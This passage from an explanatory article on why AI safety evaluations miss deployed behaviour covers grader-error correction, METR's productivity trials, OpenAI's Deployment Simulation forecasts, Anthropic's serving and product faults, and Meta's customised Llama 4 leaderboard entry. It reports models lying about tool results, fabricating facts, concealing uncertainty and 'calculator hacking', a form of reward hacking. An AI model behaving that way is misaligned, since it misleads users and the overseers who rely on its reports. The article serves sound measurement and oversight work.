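$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in p gives

$$q = (Se + Sp - 1)\,p + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for p gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

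For the retailer this is

$$p = \frac{0.0015 + 0.999 - 1}{0.9 + 0.999 - 1} = \frac{0.0005}{0.899} \approx 0.00056$$

or about 56 true cases per 100,000. The grader catches about 50 of them and wrongly flags about 100 of the 99,944 clean conversations, which makes 150. If the evaluation had forecast 56 per 100,000, the uncorrected flags would have made a perfect forecast look too low by a factor of nearly three.

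Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arises because the researchers who validated the test checked its specificity on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

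Rare behaviours make this problem worse. To measure a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the retailer's staff might read 10,000 clean conversations and expect to find that the grader wrongly flagged 10 of them. By chance they could easily count 5, which would give a corrected rate of 111 per 100,000, or 15, which would give zero. A count above 15 would give a negative rate, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a GPT-5.4 classifier with a false-flag rate of 3.2%, sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flags a smaller share than that.

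A weak grader also makes the correction unstable because the denominator is close to zero, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Comparing two corrected rates adds their uncertainties together. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected both sides of one comparison and found an interval for the difference of −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, which was too wide to show which side had the higher rate.

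For rare behaviours it is usually cheaper to check the flags. If v is the share of flags that turn out to be right, the standard formula for v, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives, rearranges to

$$p = \frac{q \cdot v}{Se}$$

If the staff read 300 flagged conversations and confirm 100, then v is one third and the formula again gives 56 per 100,000. The 95% interval is about 47 to 64, provided the sensitivity is 90%. The sensitivity is hard to check because the cases that the grader missed are scattered among nearly 100,000 conversations that nobody has read.

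A grader can miss almost everything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's food-ordering agent, which uses an automated check to pass or fail each conversation. In a batch of 100 generated conversations, the check passed every one, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Anyone relying on the check would have missed a real gap. The correction cannot help here, because for a check that flags nothing and catches nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The check missed the defects because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model also scored the conversations and often detected the defects, but the check did not use its scores.

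Using the same grader in the test and in deployment, as OpenAI did, removes one source of false gaps, but the grader's errors don't cancel out. Suppose the true rate of misled customers doubles from 50 to 100 per 100,000. The retailer's grader would flag about 145 conversations before and 190 after, an apparent rise of 31%. The grader may also make more mistakes on live conversations than on test ones. Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction is valid only if the error rates also hold for the data being corrected, and they suspect that the biggest barrier to using it is a lack of good information about those rates.

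### Why complaints are slow evidence

Complaints need no grader, but most people who have a bad experience don't report it. Suppose a new fault affects 20 in 100,000 of the retailer's conversations, 2% of the affected customers complain, and the assistant handles a million conversations a week. The fault then produces four complaints a week. If the retailer already receives about 100 complaints a week for other reasons, ordinary variation of 10 or so either way will hide those four. After w weeks, the extra complaints stand out from that variation (by two standard deviations) only if

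$$4w > 2\sqrt{100w}$$

which takes 25 weeks. By then the retailer may have replaced the assistant.

These figures are invented, but low and uneven response rates are common. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about their use of AI, about 2% of the people it emailed responded, while the rate among its own staff and their contacts was far higher. Complaint rates are uneven too, and a news story about refunds could double the number of complaints without any change in the assistant. People also can't complain about problems they don't notice, and a customer may never find out that the assistant gave their address to a stranger.

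### METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools

A randomised experiment avoids many of these problems, if people are willing to take part. METR ran one from February to June 2025 to measure how much AI tools sped up experienced programmers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though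 they were free to use other tools or none.

Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks. Both can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code and developers may split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance and measured the time each one took:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

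A negative S means that AI saved time. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The measured slowdown was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate corrects for that imbalance.

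The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and remained wrong after using it for months.

Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against the objection that the developers were slower because they didn't know how to use the tools, though the researchers warned that these subgroups were too small for firm conclusions. They thought several features of the setting had contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, and that AI might well help with new projects or unfamiliar code.

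The result seemed to conflict with METR's own evaluations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and many of the tasks in the trial took people about that long. This suggested that the model could do half of such tasks by itself, yet it slowed people down.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) investigated this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects by itself. Its code passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time, roughly in line with the model's time horizon. METR staff then read 15 attempts in full and found none that a project could have accepted without more work. The four of these that had passed the automated tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, because of problems such as missing tests and poor documentation. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.

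METR suggested that this difference between passing tests and finishing the job explains part of the conflict. If so, the benchmark and the trial could both have been accurate, because automated tests check whether code works, while the developers had to meet their projects' full standards. The evidence is thin, since finding no acceptable attempts out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, and METR's staff made the repair estimates, which they called very rough. An agent working alone also differs from a developer with an assistant.

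Whether a gap existed depended on the choice of reference measure. If METR had only asked the developers, it would have reported that AI saved them 20% of their time, and there would have been no conflict to explain.

### The follow-up that lost its participants

The 19% slowdown is a historical result about early-2025 tools. METR began a larger second study with newer tools in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) announced in February that the new data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

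The design needed developers who would do half of their tasks without AI, and fewer and fewer were willing to, especially as METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Randomisation can't fix this, because it only applies to tasks that enter the study. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other 30, and all 100 would take equally long without AI. The true saving is 18.5%. If the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the study, even a perfectly run experiment will show a saving of only 5%.

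The data had other problems. Some developers dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI than without it.

The raw results were time savings of 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown). METR thinks these figures likely understate the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are the ones developers expected AI to help most. From these data and its conversations with participants, METR still inferred that AI tools probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the data only very weak evidence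 of how much more.

An outside reanalysis fits METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain. If tasks with high expected gains benefit more, leaving many of them out lowers the average speed-up. The reanalysis can't show by how much, because nobody timed the missing tasks.

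METR is considering several new designs. Assigning AI access by developer instead of by task would give developers less reason to hold tasks back, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more developers to accept the rules. METR could also set fixed tasks, as older studies did, though these may be less like the developers' real work.

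Surveys are cheaper, and METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 produced much larger estimates. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR doubts that the answers are accurate, partly because participants in the 2025 trial had overestimated their gains by about 40 percentage points. It also examined the seven people who claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

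## When forecasts are wrong by a measurable factor

A gap that remains after these checks may still follow a pattern, which a record of earlier forecasts can reveal. Few developers have such a record, because most safety tests don't forecast rates. OpenAI forecasts them with a method called Deployment Simulation and has published its forecasts alongside what happened after release.

### How Deployment Simulation works

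Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, X, while an older model, Y, is still answering users. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes five steps.

1. The developer picks random user messages from recent conversations with Y, keeps each conversation up to that message, and removes the rest.
2. X writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product.
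3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. The developer freezes the graders by fixing the written instructions that a model follows to label each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with X, and the developer compares the two rates.

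Write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour of kind c when X answers messages from Y's conversations, and r_c(X) for the rate once X is in use. The forecast is that the two will be about equal:

$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y)$$

The test inputs are real messages, and the same graders are used before and after deployment. In the paper's measurements, GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. The main simplification is that the model being tested writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would react to it. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

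The researchers tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and reconstructed what the method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

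### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's summary of its work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

Knowing whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common may be enough for a launch decision. OpenAI compared its Deployment Simulation method with its existing "challenging prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Those tests cover nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

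The challenging prompts did a little better than this suggests. Three of their six misses were ties on extremism, where the test recorded no failures for any of the models and so predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, neither much better than a coin toss.

Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for Deployment Simulation, compared with 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates without running any test.

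### No overall advantage over assuming no change

OpenAI tested its method against exactly this naive forecast, that each rate would stay where it was under the previous model. The researchers scored every forecast by how improbable it made the actual count. If graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. Deployment Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the naive forecast (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as evidence of an advantage).

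This score gives more weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories decided the result. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, very close to the simulation's forecast of 198. Fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true despite signs in its reasoning that it isn't, rose only from 268 to 322, but the simulation forecast 127. These two results almost cancelled out in the score. Most of the remaining deficit came from one very bad forecast for a behaviour called calculator hacking.

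The researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests, and the result changed twice afterwards. They filed the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the naive forecast look much worse than it was.

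| Forecasts | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, more realistic simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

According to the paper, the last figure in the right-hand column shouldn't count as confirmation, because the corrections came after the researchers had seen the outcomes.

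The simulation was more accurate than the naive forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most for safety, which is reasonable, but splitting the categories this way favours the simulation. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories picked because their rates changed, and nobody knows before a launch which categories those will be.

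### Two sources of error

A forecast can miss because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. OpenAI separated the two by running a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. In that run the messages are right by construction, so any remaining error must come from the environment (or from chance). The full error is the product of the two:

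$$\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)} = \underbrace{\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X \to X)}}_{\text{different messages}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X)}}_{\text{different environment}}$$

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulation with the new model's own messages gives 20, and the real rate is 10. The forecast matches the real rate only because the messages used in the forecast halved the estimate and the simulated environment doubled it.

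For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This surprised the researchers and is encouraging, because improving a simulation is easier than predicting what users will type. They had sampled messages from a long period, and they now think that using only the most recent ones might also reduce the error from predicting users' messages.

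A developer can't run the simulation with messages from a new model's own conversations until that model is in use, but it can run this check on an already deployed model at any time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document, includes the check for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations, its rates in the simulation differed from those in real use. The card acknowledges "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates and calls the method experimental.

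### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, a model uses its web browser tool to do a sum and then behaves as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers intended. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, the automated audit would have found the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. That is encouraging, but it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

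For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It also got the direction of change wrong, predicting a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate actually tripled.

Multiplying the next forecast of calculator hacking by 21 would not necessarily correct it, because the paper attributes most of this error to the environment. If different messages account for a factor of 2.5 at most, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main problem, here and in other categories, was that the simulated replies didn't come from the software pipeline that serves ChatGPT users. They haven't shown which difference between the pipelines mattered. But calculator hacking depends on how a model uses its browser tool, so it may well be unusually sensitive to the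 software around the model.

The first of the five assumptions, that the tested system is the deployed system, failed in that case. The factor of 21 describes how one model behaved in one faulty imitation of ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has since fixed the pipeline, so the next forecast could be accurate without correction, and multiplying it by 21 would then make it 21 times too high.

### Simulating the tools

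A shared pipeline solves only part of the problem, because tools depend on files and services that change. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which read or alter files. The developer can't easily recreate every file and service as it was at the time, and can't run an unreleased model on the live ones because the test might cause the kind of damage it was meant to predict.

OpenAI addresses this by having a second model simulate the tools' responses. It tested the method on about 120,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The second model received the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. It mistakenly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the second model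 lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's simulation looks realistic to one judge, GPT-5.4, but a better judge might still tell it from real use. For forecasting, it matters more whether the model misbehaves as often in the simulation as in real use. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the model's misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. OpenAI has continued such tests, and reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

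### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally see a developer's private conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations that used recent private data.

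That is a modest loss, considering how much chatbot use has changed since 2023. The forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is not much above chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to tell common problems from rare ones, but they would be much less useful for predicting whether a rate of 20 per 100,000 will rise to 40.

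Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and some of OpenAI's graders rely on it to judge whether the model knew that what it said was false. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for one category, in which a model hides its uncertainty.

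### Calculating a correction

Suppose the retailer adopts this method to forecast how often its assistant will mislead customers. Over four launches, the observed rate was 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2 times the forecast. The forecast for the fifth launch is 10 per 100,000 conversations. What rate should the retailer expect?

Errors that multiply are easiest to handle as logarithms. The natural logarithms of the four ratios are 0.588, 0.742, 0.642 and 0.788. Their mean is m = 0.690, and e^0.690 is about 2, so the corrected forecast is about 20 per 100,000.

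The spread of the ratios gives the margin of error. The standard deviation of the logarithms is s = 0.092. With n = 4 launches, the 95% prediction interval, meaning the range that should contain the next observed rate 95% of the time, is

$$10 \times e^{\,m \,\pm\, t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}} = 10 \times e^{\,0.690 \,\pm\, 3.18 \times 0.092 \times 1.118}$$

which runs from about 14 to 28. The multiplier t is 3.18, instead of the familiar 1.96, because four launches give only a rough idea of how much the ratio varies. The term 1/n allows for error in the estimated mean.

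Suppose the observed rate is 200 per 100,000, a ratio of 20. The highest ratio that fits the interval is about 2.8, so something has happened that didn't happen in the first four launches. If the retailer added the new ratio to the record and recalculated, the next forecast of 10 per 100,000 would be corrected to about 32, with an interval from 1.4 to about 730, which is too wide to guide any decision. The retailer would do better to stop correcting forecasts and find out what changed.

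OpenAI's own figures for harassment closely resemble the retailer's first four launches.

| Release | Forecast per 100,000 | Observed per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 |

An evaluator who had applied the average of the first two ratios to GPT-5.4 would have forecast about 68, which is 8% too high. The uncorrected forecast was 42% too low.

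Harassment has the steadiest ratio of the nine categories with figures for all three releases, but nobody picked it in advance. For assistance with violent wrongdoing, the ratios were 1.4, 4.0 and 1.0. Applying the average of the first two to GPT-5.4 would have changed an exactly correct forecast of 15.9 to 37. With only two or three launches on record, an evaluator can't easily tell a stable ratio from one that has looked stable by chance.

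Even the harassment factor of 1.8 may be out of date. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast that about 0.056% of replies would be flagged for harassment, or 56 per 100,000. Multiplying by 1.8 raises that to about 100 per 100,000. However, the forecast excludes the other safeguards that OpenAI runs alongside the model, and the company expects the real rate to be lower than 56. And if the faulty pipeline made the earlier forecasts too low, repairing it also removed the reason for the correction.

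### What an average factor hides

A correction factor that is right on average can be wrong for every group of users. Suppose the retailer forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, 5 from customers who write in English and 5 from those who write in other languages. The observed rates are 5 and 15. The overall factor is 2, but the factor is 1 for English and 3 for other languages. If the retailer then expands abroad and the next forecast is 2 cases in English and 8 in other languages, applying the overall factor still gives 20. If each group's own factor stays the same, the true rate is 26 (2 plus 24).

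GPT-5.4's results show the same problem across kinds of misbehaviour. The observed rates were on average about 1.5 times the forecasts (geometric mean). Multiplying all 20 forecasts by that factor would have improved 9 and made 11 worse, even though the factor was calculated from the same data. For example, the simulation-based forecast was that GPT-5.4 would conceal uncertainty in 339 replies per 100,000. The real rate was 247, so the correction would have made the forecast less accurate by raising it to about 500.

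In the public-data test, the size of the forecast errors varied with the kind of work the model was doing. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories as most closely connected to agents and tools, such as lying about tool results. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats (about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages), so it contains little of the work in which such misbehaviour arises.

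These groups were easy to find because the researchers had already labelled them. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for groups that nobody had labelled, though they studied the calibration of models' confidence in their own answers rather than of forecasts. A model may be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and the two errors can cancel in the overall figure. They trained a program to find such groups in the answers of 12 language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the error in the worse group was substantially larger than the overall error, and that group contained 41% of the test questions on average. An evaluator who checks only the total wouldn't notice similar errors in forecasts of deployed behaviour, though nobody has shown that such forecasts hide errors to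 the same extent.

### Corrections from an unrepresentative sample

A correction also depends on where its data came from. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) uses a computer simulation to show how badly this can go wrong. An AI agent proposes changes to itself, such as edits to its own instructions, and an evaluator scores each change. Because the evaluator may be too generous, Lonkar's procedure compares its scores with a more trustworthy measurement on a separate calibration sample. It then subtracts the excess, plus a margin for chance, and accepts a change only if the remaining improvement is at least 0.05.

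The procedure worked when the calibration sample was representative. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed changes for each of several combinations of bias and sample size. With the correction, no campaign accepted a harmful change. Without it, 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns accepted at least one when the evaluator overstated every improvement by 0.25.

Lonkar then deliberately broke the assumption. Every proposed change was harmful, with a true effect of −0.10. The evaluator still added 0.25, but on the calibration sample it added only 0.05. The corrected score was therefore, on average and before the margin for chance,

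$$-0.10 + 0.25 - 0.05 = +0.10$$

which is above the threshold. All 3,000 campaigns accepted a harmful change.

The result follows almost directly from the numbers Lonkar chose, and the experiment involved no real agent, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But each of the two samples contained 100,000 observations per proposed change, and collecting more would only have shrunk the margin for chance and made acceptance more certain. A developer would be in a similar position if it derived a correction from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and applied it to enterprise customers, whose conversations OpenAI left out of its study. The correction might work for those customers too, but a larger sample of ordinary conversations couldn't show whether it does.

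## When the tested system is not the deployed system

A chatbot or coding agent combines a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), a setting for how long the model reasons, rules for what it keeps from earlier in a session, tools, and the hardware and software that run it all. A developer can change any of the other parts without changing the weights. An evaluation tests one combination, and its score is evidence about another only if the differences between them don't matter.

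Even mundane differences, such as limits on computing resources, can change an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which only the computing resources available to the agent varied. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the tightest ones. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level mostly stopped tasks from crashing and barely changed the score. Beyond that, the agent could take approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. A team that tests with generous limits and deploys with tight ones has therefore measured a more capable agent than its users get. The effect depends on the tasks, and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory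 added only 1.54 points.

### Three server faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that serve its models.

The first began on August 5, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

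The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The fault occasionally assigned high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

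The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. It could remove the most probable next token from the model's options. An older workaround had hidden the bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem. They confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer's attempt to investigate it could make it disappear.

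Anthropic's evaluations didn't catch the decline. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after a bad token. Another is that the evaluations were too noisy. Some invented numbers show how hard the routing fault would have been to see. Suppose misrouted requests succeed 60% of the time and all others 90%. If f is the share that go astray, the overall success rate falls by

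$$f \times (0.90 - 0.60)$$

Suppose requests succeed 90% of the time on the correct server and 60% of the time on the wrong one. If a routing fault sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong server, the average success rate falls by 0.24 percentage points, and an evaluator would need about 250,000 requests before the fault and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 4.8 points, and about 700 requests before and 700 after would be enough. Both calculations assume that the test requests pass through the faulty router. If they go to a separate test server, the evaluator won't detect the fault however many requests they send. A user whose requests all go to the wrong server gets a 60% success rate, whatever the average across users.

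The overlap between the faults made them harder to diagnose. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and many users noticed nothing, so the complaints looked like random decline. When complaints spiked on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's change in traffic. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic later developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

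### Three product changes in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, attributed the problems this time to the product around the model.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
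| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic's tests of the first change showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, but the company misjudged whether users would prefer speed or quality. Most users kept the new default, so from March 4 scores measured at high effort no longer described the product most of them were using.

The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an idle session. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

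This bug went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and later resumed, a condition that designers of automated evaluations have little reason to recreate. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder for engineers to reproduce, and a separate change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

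The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, but the drop is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared in both models.

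Users' experiences depended on the date, the model and their habits. Those who worked without a break saw only the effects of lower effort, while those who went to lunch came back to an assistant that no longer had its reasoning from the morning. None of the three changes was in force on April 12, but one was a week later. Anyone who tested the same models through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model, would have found nothing wrong on any of these dates.

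Outsiders also had some evidence from session records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent increasingly edited code before researching it and that its reasoning became shallower. These findings fit Anthropic's explanation, although that explanation doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

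Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality. These measures would probably have caught the brevity instruction, but they are less certain to catch another bug that appears only after an hour of idleness.

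### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Anthropic tested its products and then changed them, but a developer can also submit one system for evaluation and release another. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. In April 2025, its operators announced that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduces their statement and quotes Meta's launch text, which gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version".

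That version ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it fell to fifth once LMArena adjusted for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

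The rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that there was no notice that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. The votes were real, and second place may have been a fair result for the tested model, but Meta released a different one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, and that nothing guaranteed that a listed model matched the public one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if the developer releases that variant. If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating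 would be about 20 points too high on average.

### An error guarantee that depended on the settings

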